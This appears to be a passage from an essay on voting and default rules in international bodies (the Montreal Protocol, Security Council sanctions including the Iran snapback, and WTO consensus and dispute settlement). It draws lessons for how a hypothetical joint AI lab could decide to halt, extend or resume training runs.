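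Cheap substitutes probably explain more. Many industrial countries reported at the London meeting that they were well ahead of the Protocol's timetable, and several described good cooperation from their industries. A government in that position gives up little by agreeing to a stricter limit, and its companies may gain if competitors abroad have to switch too. This also helps explain why countries could reach consensus. Substitutes don't explain why poorer countries agreed, since several said at the same meeting that they couldn't meet the deadlines without money and technology.

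According to UNEP's text, the London Amendment created a Multilateral Fund to pay the agreed extra costs of developing countries. The parties also acknowledged that these countries' ability to comply would depend on this help. A country that couldn't meet a limit because the help was inadequate could notify the secretariat, and the others could not start the non-compliance procedure against it until their next meeting had considered the case. A developing country that lost a vote would therefore have had some protection from the consequences.

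The trade rules put countries outside the treaty at a disadvantage. The 1987 text banned imports of the listed chemicals from non-parties within a year of taking effect, and the London Amendment banned exports to them from 1993. The amendment also treated a country that hadn't accepted the limits on a particular chemical as a non-party for that chemical, which gave governments a reason to ratify each new amendment. A country outside the treaty could avoid the bans by showing that it complied with the limits anyway.

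The funding, the trade rules and the substitutes all arrived within the same few years, so we can't tell from the record how much each contributed. The fund and the new voting rule were part of the same amendment. The clearest effect of the decision procedure was on speed, because governments that had agreed on stricter limits didn't have to wait for dozens of parliaments to ratify them. This saved well over a year in 1990.

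This power to bind everyone would have been less useful if countries could have left without losing much. A government that objects to a majority decision can comply, ignore it or withdraw, and the trade bans made withdrawal unattractive. Members of a joint lab might lose much less by leaving, particularly a member that could continue a halted run at home with its own computers and researchers.

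## Deciding how a measure ends: Security Council sanctions

The Montreal Protocol's parties wanted most of their limits to be permanent, so they had little need for a rule on ending them. UN Security Council sanctions usually have a more temporary purpose, which is to press a government or group to change its behavior. For example, the Council may order every UN member to stop trading with the target or to freeze its money. How easily the Council can lift sanctions depends on whether the resolution that imposed them set an end date.

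### The reverse veto

If a resolution has no end date, the sanctions continue until the Council adopts another resolution to lift them, which any permanent member can veto. A permanent member needs the votes of at least eight other countries to impose sanctions, but it can keep them in force alone. David Caron, a scholar of international law, called this the "reverse veto" in 1993.

The Council imposed an almost total trade embargo on Iraq in August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and set no end date. After the war, in April 1991, it added conditions for lifting the embargo. The ban on buying Iraqi oil would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. But that agreement required another vote, so the United States could still keep the ban in force with its veto.

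By the mid-1990s France, Russia and China wanted to ease the embargo. In 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said her government did not agree that disarmament alone should end the sanctions. This gave Iraq less reason to disarm, since it might do everything the resolution required and still face an American veto.

The Council made exceptions to its embargo on Iraq. From 1996 it let Iraq sell some oil to buy food and medicine, for 180 days at a time. This relief expired unless the Council renewed it, while the embargo needed no renewal. In 1999 the Council offered to suspend the embargo for 120 days at a time if Iraq cooperated with new inspectors, but Iraq refused. The suspension would have ended automatically within days of a bad report from the inspectors, unless the Council decided otherwise.

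The embargo ended in May 2003, after the United States and the United Kingdom had overthrown the Iraqi government. But the Council kept an asset freeze on listed people and organizations linked to the old government. The committee that manages the list was still removing names in October 2026, according to an item published with the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*.

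The reverse veto can be useful. A country that gives up fighting in return for sanctions can rely on them to last, and the target can't simply wait for them to expire. But governments that foresee a reverse veto have a reason to vote against sanctions in the first place. Caron suggested that a resolution could set an easier voting rule for ending its sanctions.

### Mandates that expire

A simpler remedy is an end date, which the Council has often used since 2000. The measure then stops unless the Council votes to renew it, so any permanent member can end it by voting against renewal. Russia ended the sanctions on Mali this way in August 2023. Thirteen members voted to renew them, Russia voted against and China abstained, and the travel bans and asset freezes ended the next day.

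The sanctions on North Korea have no end date, but the panel of experts that investigated breaches had a mandate of one year at a time. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal. The vote was again 13 in favour and 1 against, with China abstaining, and the panel stopped work at the end of April. The sanctions remain in force without a panel to check whether countries obey them, since the United States can veto lifting the sanctions and Russia can veto restoring the panel. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team outside the UN that October.

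Russia and China had reportedly asked that the North Korean sanctions, too, expire each year unless the Council renewed them. That would have turned the reverse veto into an ordinary one, and the United States would have needed Russian and Chinese consent for each renewal.

### The Ombudsperson for the Al-Qaida list

The Council has made it much easier to take people and organizations off its Al-Qaida sanctions list, which now also covers Islamic State. A committee of all fifteen Council members manages the list by consensus, so originally any one member could keep a name on it.

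In 2008 the European Union's highest court ruled that the EU had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the Security Council's sanctions list, without giving him a fair chance to respond. The following year the Council created an independent Ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list, and in 2011 strengthened the office through resolution 1989.

A person or organization on the list can now petition the Ombudsperson, who collects information from governments, talks to the petitioner and sends the committee a report. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name, it stays. If the recommendation is to remove it, the sanctions end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless one of two things happens:

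- All fifteen members agree to keep the name on the list.
- A member asks for the case to go to the full Council, which has another 60 days to decide.

This is a reversed default, similar to the WTO's rule for panel reports. One member that accepts the recommendation can secure the removal unless a member that objects takes the case to the Council, where the veto applies. The sanctions stay in force while the Council considers the case, and resolution 1989 is unclear about what happens if the Council reaches no decision.

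By December 2021, the committee had granted 65 of the 88 completed requests, or about three-quarters (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2021). These decisions removed 60 people and 28 organizations from the list. By early 2024, 106 cases had been completed (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2024). A later report lists one more removal and one more refusal, with four cases pending (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2024). Kadi came off the list in 2012.

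No member is known to have sent a recommendation to the Council. The committee may have agreed with most of the removals anyway, so those might have happened without the 60-day rule. The rule also depends on someone the members trust to judge evidence, and it covers only this list. To be removed from other UN sanctions lists, people generally still need the agreement of every member of the relevant committee.

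### How the snapback worked

In July 2015, Iran made a deal with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. Iran would limit its nuclear program, and in return the Council would lift its sanctions. The Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but under the usual rules Russia or China could have vetoed that.

The solution, in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, was to make the Council vote on keeping the sanctions lifted. The procedure, usually called the snapback, had four steps:

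1. A state participating in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance".
2. Any Council member can submit a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes within 30 days of the notification.
4. If the draft fails, six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day, "unless the Security Council decides otherwise".

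France, the United Kingdom or the United States could therefore start the process and guarantee the outcome by vetoing the draft. The Council could not use the words "decides otherwise" to prevent this, because such a decision would also need a resolution, which the same state could veto. Russia and China could veto a new resolution imposing sanctions, but a veto could not help them here because they needed the Council to adopt a resolution.

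The state that gave notice could still stop the process within the 30 days by reporting that the problem was resolved. Restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts that had complied with the deal. Both provisions made the procedure less drastic, although Iran had warned that it would treat any restored sanctions as grounds to stop honoring the deal.

The Council used the same technique to make some nuclear sales to Iran easier. If a commission of the deal's participants recommended a sale, the sale was approved unless the Council rejected it within five working days. A permanent member could therefore protect a sale by vetoing its rejection.

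The resolution also had an end date of 18 October 2025. If nobody had used the snapback by then, all the resolution's provisions would end, the old sanctions could not return under it, and the Council would stop considering the Iranian nuclear issue. A government that wanted to use the snapback had to give notice by about mid-September so that the 30 days would run out in time.

All fifteen members voted for this arrangement, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The snapback may have made the unanimous vote possible, because governments that distrusted Iran could agree to lift sanctions knowing that restoring them would not require Russia's consent.

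### The American attempt of 2020

The United States left the nuclear deal in May 2018, but on 20 August 2020 it notified the Council that it was starting the snapback. It argued, in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), that resolution 2231 listed "the United States" as a participant and so gave it a fixed right to give notice. It said that leaving the deal, which it called a non-binding political arrangement, could not change the text of the resolution.

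Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members, including France and the United Kingdom, objected that a country that had left the deal was no longer a participant. Nobody submitted a draft to keep the sanctions lifted. The Council's Indonesian president didn't submit one because, he said, he was not in a position to take further action without agreement among the members.

The United States held that this could not stop the snapback, since the sanctions would return if the Council adopted nothing. In September it declared them restored. Almost every other government continued to treat the sanctions as lifted, and the next American administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

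The Council never formally ruled on the American claim to have standing. In 2020, its members expressed their views and the president declined to act. Iran's Mission to the UN has since claimed, incorrectly, that the Council "confirmed" that the United States lacked standing. A draft denying the claim might not have helped, because, as Sievers and Daws pointed out at the time, the United States could have used the "double veto" against it. The procedure specified what would happen after a valid notification but didn't name anyone to decide whether a notification was valid.

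### The restoration of 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had stayed in the deal, gave notice on 28 August 2025. This time the Council's president, South Korea, submitted a draft to keep the sanctions lifted. On 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for the draft, nine members voted against it, and Guyana and South Korea abstained (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*).

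The draft received only four of the nine yes votes it needed, so it would have failed even without the three permanent members' vetoes. The reversed default still mattered, because Russia and China could have vetoed a resolution to restore the sanctions even if all nine members that voted against the draft had supported it.

The British representative told the Council that her country had offered to extend resolution 2231 if Iran cooperated with inspectors, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations, but that Iran had not taken these steps. Russia and China then proposed extending the deal and the resolution for six months, until April 2026. On 26 September the Council rejected this by the same vote, with 4 in favour, 9 against and 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council fails to adopt resolution extending Joint Comprehensive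 Plan of Action* (2025).

The 30 days ended the next day. The three European governments held that the sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich time, which was still the evening of 27 September in New York.

### The legal dispute

Before the notification, Russia's mission to the UN had argued in Polyanskiy (2025), *Letter dated 11 August 2025*, that the European governments could not go straight to the Council. The nuclear deal had its own procedure, under which complaints went first to a commission of the participants and could then go to their ministers and an advisory board. In Russia's view, that procedure had never properly begun because the participants had not agreed on basic matters such as when its deadlines started.

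Britain replied that the resolution required only a participant's notification, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution's wording favors this reading, since it only "encourages" participants to use the deal's procedures and refers to what the notifying state "believes". Russia has a point that the deal is annexed to the resolution and calls for a complaining state to make good-faith efforts to settle the matter first. But Russia also says that the participants had to fix the gaps in the complaints procedure by consensus. If so, Iran could have prevented any snapback by refusing to agree on the fixes, which would have defeated the purpose of a mechanism designed to avoid a veto.

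Russia also argued that the European governments could not claim rights under the deal because they had broken it themselves. They had kept sanctions that the deal required them to lift in October 2023. China blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal, which it said left Iran no choice but to reduce its compliance. France answered that Iran had been abandoning its commitments since 2019 and had exceeded every limit in the deal. Each side could point to an earlier breach by the other, and no court or other neutral body was responsible for weighing those breaches.

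The Russian letter also raises an objection that is more useful to a drafter. Resolution 2231 has no procedure for lifting the sanctions again after a snapback, so they could last indefinitely. The United States replied in the Council that diplomacy could still remove them. That would require a new resolution, which the United States could veto. A procedure designed to get around the Russian and Chinese vetoes had thus given each Western permanent member a reverse veto, the power to keep the sanctions in place.

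Whether resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 depends on whether the snapback triggered in August was valid. Russia, China and Iran say the snapback was invalid, so the resolution expired on that date and the Council's work on the issue ended. The European governments point out that this expiry did not apply if the snapback had already restored the old resolutions.

### Sanctions without enforcement

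The Council's majority has treated the sanctions as valid since September 2025. But the committee that oversees them works by consensus, and two of its members deny that it exists. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) describes the state of its work in June:

- The committee had held no meetings since September 2025 and had no chair.
- It had not approved the eight experts whom the UN proposed for its monitoring panel, or an American update to the sanctions list, apparently because China and Russia objected.
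- It had considered 13 requests to exempt money from the asset freeze and let all of them through. Each time, China and Russia wrote that they did not recognize the committee.
- It could not agree on a report to the Council.

The dispute also affected committees that have nothing to do with Iran, because the Council normally agrees on all committee chairs together. By August 2026 it still had not agreed on any chairs for the year. The ten elected members and the five countries about to join called this the longest such delay in the Council's history, in a joint statement quoted in The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026).

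In September the International Atomic Energy Agency's board, which oversees the UN's nuclear inspectors, referred Iran to the Council. Russia's ambassador responded that his country would not allow sanctions on Iran "under any circumstances", according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). A week later Russia and China vetoed the American draft to renew the panel of experts. The panel had no members at the time, but the Council would now have to adopt a new resolution before any could be appointed.

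The result resembles the North Korean case. Western governments can prevent the Council from lifting the sanctions, and Russia and China can stop it from monitoring them. On 1 October, the US ambassador announced a plan to set up an independent panel with other countries but did not explain how it would work, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*.

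The ambassador also claimed that Russia had sent Iran fighter aircraft and armored vehicles in late 2025, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). Such shipments would have broken the restored sanctions as the United States understands them. A UN panel could have investigated such a claim.

It is hard to tell what the sanctions have achieved, because the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, and any effect of the sanctions on Iran's nuclear policy is impossible to separate from the effects of the war. As its drafters intended, the snapback prevented Russia and China from blocking the return of the sanctions, but it could not make the two countries carry them out.

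### Choosing how a halt ends

A joint AI lab has the same choice when its members halt a training run. Suppose it has ten members with one vote each, and needs seven votes both to let a halted run resume and to extend a halt:

| Kind of halt | If no proposal gets seven votes | What any four members can do |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | The run stays stopped | Keep it stopped indefinitely |
| Expires after 30 days | The run resumes on day 31 | Let it resume by refusing an extension |
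| Automatically restored after a complaint | The run stops again 30 days after the complaint | Stop it again, if one of them may complain |

An open-ended halt makes sense if resuming the run by mistake could be disastrous. Its weakness, as in the Iraqi case, is that members can keep it in place for reasons unrelated to the original problem. Stating the conditions for resuming helps only if someone other than those members can decide that the lab has met them. The agreement could give this job to an independent safety officer, whose recommendation to resume would take effect after a set period unless the members rejected it. The number of votes required to resume could also fall over time, for instance from seven to six after three months.

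A halt that expires suits a warning that the staff can investigate quickly. It is easier to agree to because opponents know when it will end, but they have little reason to cooperate with the investigation if they can wait for the halt to expire. If the investigation might take longer than 30 days, the members should be able to extend the halt with fewer than seven votes.

Automatic restoration is most useful when some members would otherwise refuse to let a run resume, because they can agree more easily if they know they can stop it again without persuading the others. But 30 days is far too long for an urgent danger. In that case the run should stop as soon as a member complains, while the others decide whether it may continue. That gives one member a lot of power to disrupt the lab, so the agreement might limit how often a member can complain or require a second member to support each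 complaint.

The agreement should also specify whether a member that has left can still complain, who decides within a day or two whether a complaint is valid, and how the restored halt ends. The inspectors who check that the computers are off need a mandate that lasts as long as the halt, and appointing them shouldn't require every member's consent.

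## Planning for decisions without votes: consensus in the WTO

Russia and China were able to paralyze the Iran sanctions committee because it works by consensus. The WTO, which has 166 members to the committee's fifteen, makes nearly all its decisions this way. Its founding treaty also sets voting thresholds, but the members almost never use them. A joint lab could likewise negotiate its majorities carefully and then find that no member dares to use them.

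### The thresholds on paper

The treaty is the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization (WTO)* (1994), which diplomats call the Marrakesh Agreement. Each member has one vote, however much it trades. (The European Union is a member too, but it and its 27 states have only 27 votes between them.) The thresholds are in Articles IX, X and XII:

| Decision | Article | What the treaty requires |
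|---|---|---|
| Anything without a rule of its own | IX:1 | Consensus; if that fails, a majority of votes cast |
| Interpreting the agreements | IX:2 | Three-quarters of members |
| Waiving an obligation | IX:3 | Consensus, sought for up to 90 days; then three-quarters of members |
| Admitting a member | XII | Two-thirds of members |
| Sending an amendment to members for acceptance | X:1 | Consensus, sought for at least 90 days; then two-thirds of members |
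| Bringing most amendments into effect | X:3 and X:4 | Acceptance by two-thirds of members |
| Changing the rules on decisions and amendments, or the core rules on equal treatment | X:2 | Acceptance by every member |
| Adding an agreement that binds only some members | X:9 | Consensus, with no vote to fall back on |

An amendment that changes members' rights or obligations binds only those that accept it. But three-quarters of the members can then require a member that hasn't accepted it to leave the WTO or get their permission to stay.

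Article X:9 is the hardest rule to get around. Naidu (2026), in *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*, calls it "doubly locked" because members need consensus to use it and everyone's acceptance to change it. The treaty also bars members from using interpretation to avoid these requirements. Three-quarters of them can decide what a provision means, but not in a way that would "undermine the amendment provisions". The Montreal Protocol had no such safeguard when its parties used an ordinary adjustment to remove the special majority for cancelling the CFC cut. WTO members could still disagree about whether a proposed interpretation was really an amendment.

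### How voting fell out of use

The WTO took over from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty that mentioned voting as the only way to make decisions. Governments gradually came to decide by consensus anyway, and in 1994 they wrote that practice into the WTO's founding treaty while keeping voting as an option, as *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) recounts.

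In November 1995 the members agreed to seek consensus on waivers and accessions too, although the treaty lets a large majority decide both. They did so in the General Council, where their ambassadors meet between ministerial conferences. A member could still ask for a vote. Members with doubts about a proposal were supposed to attend the meeting, because the others would assume that an absent member had no objection. Earlier that year the members had voted on admitting Ecuador. Trade lawyers usually cite this as the rare example of a WTO vote, and later ones are hard to find.

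Members still use the two-thirds threshold for accepting amendments. The Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies took effect once two-thirds of them had accepted it. This threshold may have survived because members can't use it to outvote a government. Each government accepts when it is ready, and the agreement doesn't bind those that never accept.

Australia argued in 2026 that the veto is only a habit, since Article IX:1 says that members shall vote if they can't reach consensus. The African Group and the ACP Group (African, Caribbean and Pacific states) replied that 75 years of practice have made consensus the operative rule. The text favors Australia, and the drafters kept the vote even though they knew about the practice. But a member that called for a vote now might lose the support of governments that liked its proposal but feared the precedent.

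A lab could keep its voting rules in use by making votes automatic. If a proposal to halt a training run went to a vote after 24 hours without a decision, no member would have to break with custom by asking for a vote.

### Why large and small members both avoid votes

*MC14 in Yaoundé* (Junio 2026) reports that 66 WTO members, with about 70 percent of world trade, backed an agreement on electronic commerce in March 2026. The other 100 members, including the United States, have about 30 percent of world trade but could together win any ordinary majority vote. A large trading power that complains about consensus would probably like majority voting with one vote per member even less.

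Small countries have a different reason to prefer consensus. Under it, nobody can impose a new obligation on them while they object. They are numerous enough to win votes, but only if they stay together, and a country with a large market can offer one of them a lot to switch sides.

Another argument for consensus is that it encourages compliance, and Joseph Gold made a similar argument for the IMF's 85 percent rule on recommendations. WTO staff can't change a country's tariffs, so a decision works only if governments carry it out, and a government that didn't block the decision has less excuse for ignoring it.

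### Who can afford to object

All 166 members have the same right to object, but using it is much harder for some than for others. To object, a delegation has to follow the drafts, send someone to the meeting and resist pressure from bigger trading partners. Several small delegations complained in October 2026 that they couldn't keep up with the meetings on WTO reform, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026). The chair promised to review the schedule.

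Some members want to use "silence procedures" more often, under which a proposal passes if nobody objects by a deadline. Naidu of the South Centre, an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, points out that an overstretched delegation could then consent to a proposal it had not noticed.

Richard Steinberg, an American legal scholar, argued in 2002 that consensus in trade talks conceals the influence of the strongest members. In his account, the United States and the European Community couldn't outvote anyone, so they used the talks to learn what other governments would accept, and drafted packages that served their own interests. Weaker countries could refuse, but the two powers could make refusal very damaging for them.

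Steinberg's main example is the end of the negotiations that created the WTO. The Americans and Europeans left the old GATT and joined the new organization, so a country that stayed out would have lost its guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets. To keep that access, it had to join and accept the whole package, including patent rules that many developing countries had opposed.

The political scientists John Odell and Susan Sell studied a case that turned out differently. In 2001 a coalition of developing countries wanted a declaration that the WTO's patent rules should not stop governments from protecting public health. The United States and other countries with large drug companies resisted, but the coalition held together, presented the issue as health rather than trade, and got much of what it wanted. The result seems to have depended on how the countries negotiated as well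 as on the size of their markets. Still, strong members give up less in a declaration than in a treaty, and Steinberg's argument is mainly about how treaties get finished.

The 2026 disputes support part of each account. The members whose individual objections stopped a decision were Brazil, India, Turkey and the United States, none of them small. Smaller countries mostly took positions as groups. But Brazil and Turkey denied the United States something it badly wanted.

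### A ban on digital duties that had to be renewed

In 1998 WTO members agreed to a temporary moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as software downloads, e-books and streamed films. They renewed it 11 times in 27 years, usually for two years at a time, according to *India's digital trade dilemma deepens after WTO duty moratorium lapses* (Ambey, 2026).

Each renewal needed consensus, so about every two years any member could end the moratorium or ask for something in return for keeping it. Ashish Aggarwal of Nasscom, an Indian technology industry group, told Ambey that companies had therefore faced uncertainty even while the moratorium was in force. He suggested that a six-year term would suit their investment plans better.

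Rich economies, including the United States and the EU, wanted to make the moratorium permanent. Developing countries worried about losing customs revenue, as Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports. Both sides knew that opponents would have needed consensus to end a permanent moratorium.

A lab's members could face the same choice over a limit on the size of training runs. If the limit expires every two years unless they renew it by consensus, one member can end it by refusing to renew, whereas making the permission for large training runs expire instead would let one member stop those runs.

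### What happened at Yaoundé

The moratorium was due to expire at the conference of trade ministers in Yaoundé, Cameroon, or on 31 March 2026, whichever came first. The conference began on 26 March and was scheduled to end at 1 pm on 29 March. Near midnight that day, the ministers were still negotiating, and some had already left to catch flights. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, told those who remained that they had run out of time. She said the draft on electronic commerce still lacked "some important numbers", in a statement reprinted in *MC14 Reactions* (2026), a collection of documents and commentary on the conference.

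Farge (2026) reported in *Group of WTO states agrees not to impose e-commerce duties* that Brazil and Turkey had blocked the extension of the moratorium on e-commerce duties. India had opposed the moratorium in the past but was willing to extend it until 2030, subject to a condition about complaints under the WTO's intellectual property rules.

The objections were only partly about digital trade. Business Standard's *India must revisit stance on ecom moratorium at WTO after MC14* attributes the collapse to disagreements over the length of the extension and over unrelated issues, particularly agriculture. According to Kanth (2026), in *WTO*, Brazil complained in May that the ministers running the talks had drastically changed the texts on agriculture and WTO reform that ambassadors had sent from Geneva. Consensus lets a member object to one proposal to get another, but Brazil's complaint doesn't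 prove that it held up the moratorium to get concessions on farm trade.

The ministers were also considering a declaration on reforming the WTO, with a plan for further talks. Spisak (2026), in *WTO reform after Yaoundé*, describes it as a one-page text of little more than aspirations. The United States in turn refused to endorse it without a deal on the moratorium, so the Brazilian and Turkish objections indirectly blocked the reform plan as well. The plan might have failed anyway, since India opposed a substantive program of talks.

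The conference did adopt three decisions, on small economies, on help for developing countries with product and food-safety standards, and on continuing the talks about fishing subsidies. Ambassadors had already agreed on two of them in Geneva.

The rules allowed the members to vote on the moratorium once consensus had failed, but nobody seems to have asked for a vote. A simple majority also probably could not have taken away Brazil's right to charge duties that the treaties otherwise allow.

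A lab could limit this kind of bargaining by voting on a halt quickly and separately from other decisions. Members would then have less time to trade their votes for a bigger share of the computing power.

### The General Council takes over

The ministers left the unfinished texts to the General Council, which met on 6 and 7 May. Turkey dropped its objection, but Brazil still opposed a four-year extension, according to Nation Thailand's *WTO members agree e-commerce duty pact after moratorium lapses*. The Council's chair, Clare Kelly of New Zealand, said she thought a majority of members favored continuing with the Yaoundé texts (*General Council chair outlines next steps to build on momentum from MC14*). Because the WTO decides by consensus, that majority could only ask her to keep consulting.

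The Council met again in July and October without restoring the moratorium. McLoone (2026) reported in *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* that the October meeting also ended without concrete decisions on reform.

Meanwhile, the United States made its own arrangements. In early April it was one of 23 countries that promised not to charge the duties, and on 7 May it agreed with 18 others on a pact that took effect the next day. Its ambassador, Joseph Barloon, told the Council that his country would not "sit idly and wait for 166 Members to agree". Steinberg's theory would predict this, since a country with a large market has attractive alternatives when it can't get consensus.

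But the pact is less useful than the original moratorium. It doesn't bind Brazil, and the EU (2026) told the Council in July that only a multilateral moratorium would work in the long term. The harm so far seems small, since by July there was little sign that countries were rushing to introduce duties, although every member outside the new pacts was free to.

### Agreements among some of the members

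The WTO's treaty allows "plurilateral" agreements, which bind only the members that join them. One has covered government purchasing for decades. Such an agreement becomes part of WTO law when the members add it to Annex 4 of the treaty, which requires consensus under Article X:9. A single country can therefore keep an agreement out of WTO law even if the agreement would not bind that country.

Two agreements are stuck at this point:

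| | Electronic commerce | Investment facilitation |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Common rules for digital trade, including no duties on transmissions | Easier procedures for foreign investors |
| Members taking part | 66 at Yaoundé, 67 by October 2026 | 129 |
| Attempts to add it to WTO law | No consensus in February or December 2025 | No consensus at Yaoundé, with 165 of 166 members reportedly in favor |
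| What the participants have done | Agreed to bring it into effect among themselves through interim arrangements | Continued to seek its addition |

India has objected to both. Its legal argument is that Article X:9 covers only "trade agreements" and that an investment agreement isn't one. If that is right, even consensus could not add the investment agreement to Annex 4, because the treaty provides no other way to do so.

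India also has a political reason. According to Spisak, it sees plurilateral agreements as a way for bigger powers to weaken consensus and move rule-making into selective clubs. A club's rules may later become the standard for countries that had no part in writing them. This concern is serious, but it applies poorly to the investment agreement, which most developing countries have joined. Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026) notes that two-thirds of the ACP Group's members belong to the agreement, although the group rejects plurilaterals in general.

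The supporters of the electronic commerce agreement decided at Yaoundé to go ahead without India's consent. The agreement will enter into force among them once 45 have ratified it, and they still hope to bring it into WTO law later. The agreement includes the EU and China but not the United States.

They also want to use the WTO's staff. Okonjo-Iweala agreed to act as the agreement's depositary, the official who receives and keeps the ratifications. In July the United States and Brazil joined India and Pakistan in questioning the agreement's status, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026), while China and Singapore defended the interim arrangements. In October the United States told the General Council that Okonjo-Iweala had no authority to act as depositary while the agreement remained outside WTO law, and the EU defended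 her.

Naidu thinks an agreement outside the WTO raises no legal difficulty until it uses WTO staff or money. The treaty doesn't specify whether an ordinary consensus decision could authorize this. Applying the WTO's dispute procedures to an outside agreement would be harder, because it would require an amendment by consensus.

The founders of a lab should expect a similar dispute if some members want to train a model that the others won't approve. Members with enough computers could train it at home, regardless of the lab's rules. The agreement should therefore specify whether they may take the lab's staff, data or existing models with them.

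### What members want to change

All the reform proposals that Naidu reviewed describe consensus as fundamental. They disagree about what it should mean:

| Proposal | Main supporters in 2026 | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Make vetoes rarer through stated reasons, mediation, abstentions or opt-outs | Australia, China, the EU, Switzerland and the UK; the African Group supports some tools for breaking deadlocks | Mostly a change of practice |
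| Use a lighter test for procedural decisions | Australia and the EU | An interpretation by three-quarters of members, which others could contest, or an amendment that every member accepts |
| Add plurilateral agreements to WTO law despite an objection | Argentina, the EU, the UK and the United States | An amendment that every member accepts |
| Keep the rules as they are | India, the African Group, the ACP Group and the least developed countries | Nothing |

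The lighter test would make the threshold depend on the type of decision. Under Australia's version, any member could still block a fundamental decision, but a procedural one would pass unless an important part of the interests concerned continued to oppose it. Someone would have to decide which decisions were procedural, as in the Security Council, and whose opposition was important.

Argentina proposed that a country objecting to a plurilateral agreement should have to give written reasons, cite a vital national interest and bear the burden of proof. Switzerland suggested an understanding that members would not block decisions that neither affect their interests nor impose obligations on them. Both proposals are meant to address objections like India's, though India would presumably reply that the rules of the trading system are themselves one of its interests.

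Naidu seems to overstate the problem when she calls it a contradiction to affirm consensus while proposing to limit or bypass it. A government can consistently want a veto over its own obligations and think that nobody should have one over agreements among others. She argues more convincingly that such proposals face an obstacle, since the members whose veto an amendment would remove must first accept it.

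India may have become more willing to negotiate. In September it circulated a paper on safeguards for plurilateral agreements, which members discussed in October along with papers from China and the UK, according to the WTO (2026).

The talks as a whole have produced little. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) finds that members have put forward many ideas since 2022 but narrowed hardly any of their differences. In October they were still discussing how to organize the talks. According to Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026), they plan to meet again in November and December, but currently aim for some kind of outcome at the next ministerial conference in 2028.

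Some members would require consensus even for the talks. Congo proposed a working group, with the members electing its chair by consensus and also having to agree on its reports. A minority could then stall a reform without having to vote against it.

A lab whose founders begin with consensus and plan to introduce voting later could get stuck in the same way, because any member that benefits from its veto can block the change. The founders could avoid this by writing the voting rules into the founding agreement and putting a time limit on consensus. Members who want more consensus could still choose not to vote, but they may not be able to restore voting once they have given it up.

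## Letting proposals pass unless members unite against them: trade rulings and seabed mining

Under the GATT, the WTO's predecessor, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling against it. Members gave up that veto when they founded the WTO. Since 1995 a ruling has taken effect unless every member present, including the government that won, agrees to stop it.

### The loser's veto under the GATT

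A GATT dispute went to a small panel of experts, whose report had no legal force until the members adopted it by consensus. The losing government took part in that decision, so it could block the report by objecting. It could also block the creation of the panel beforehand, or the winner's request for permission to retaliate afterward.

*Arrested Norm Development* recounts that during reform talks in 1988, the European Economic Community admitted it might seem "illogical" for a party to a dispute to have this veto. Governments often let reports through anyway, probably because they wanted others to accept the rulings they won. The veto was most damaging in disputes that mattered a lot to the loser. In 1993 and 1994, after complaints from Latin American countries, two panels ruled against the Community's restrictions on banana imports, and the Community blocked both reports.

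A count of blocked reports would understate the effect of the veto. A government that expected a favorable report to be vetoed had less reason to bring a case and more reason to accept a poor settlement.

### Four decisions that now pass by default

Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, four decisions of the members' Dispute Settlement Body go through unless there is a consensus against them:

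| Decision | Article | When it goes through |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a panel | 6.1 | At the second meeting that considers the request, at the latest |
| Adopting a panel's report | 16.4 | Within 60 days of its circulation, unless a party appeals |
| Adopting a report on an appeal | 17.14 | Within 30 days of its circulation |
| Authorizing retaliation | 22.6 | Within 30 days of the end of the loser's time to comply |

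Retaliation usually means extra duties on the loser's goods, up to the value of the harm. If the loser disputes the amount, an arbitrator sets it.

There is no known case of the members rejecting a report by consensus, which would require the winner's agreement. The banana dispute gives a rare comparison between the two systems. Five countries, including Guatemala and the United States, brought a new case after 1995. The members adopted the rulings against the European Union in 1997 despite its objections, and in 1999 they let the United States impose retaliation worth $191 million a year. The EU could not block the rulings under the new rule, but it took more than a decade to comply, settling with the Latin American exporters only in 2009.

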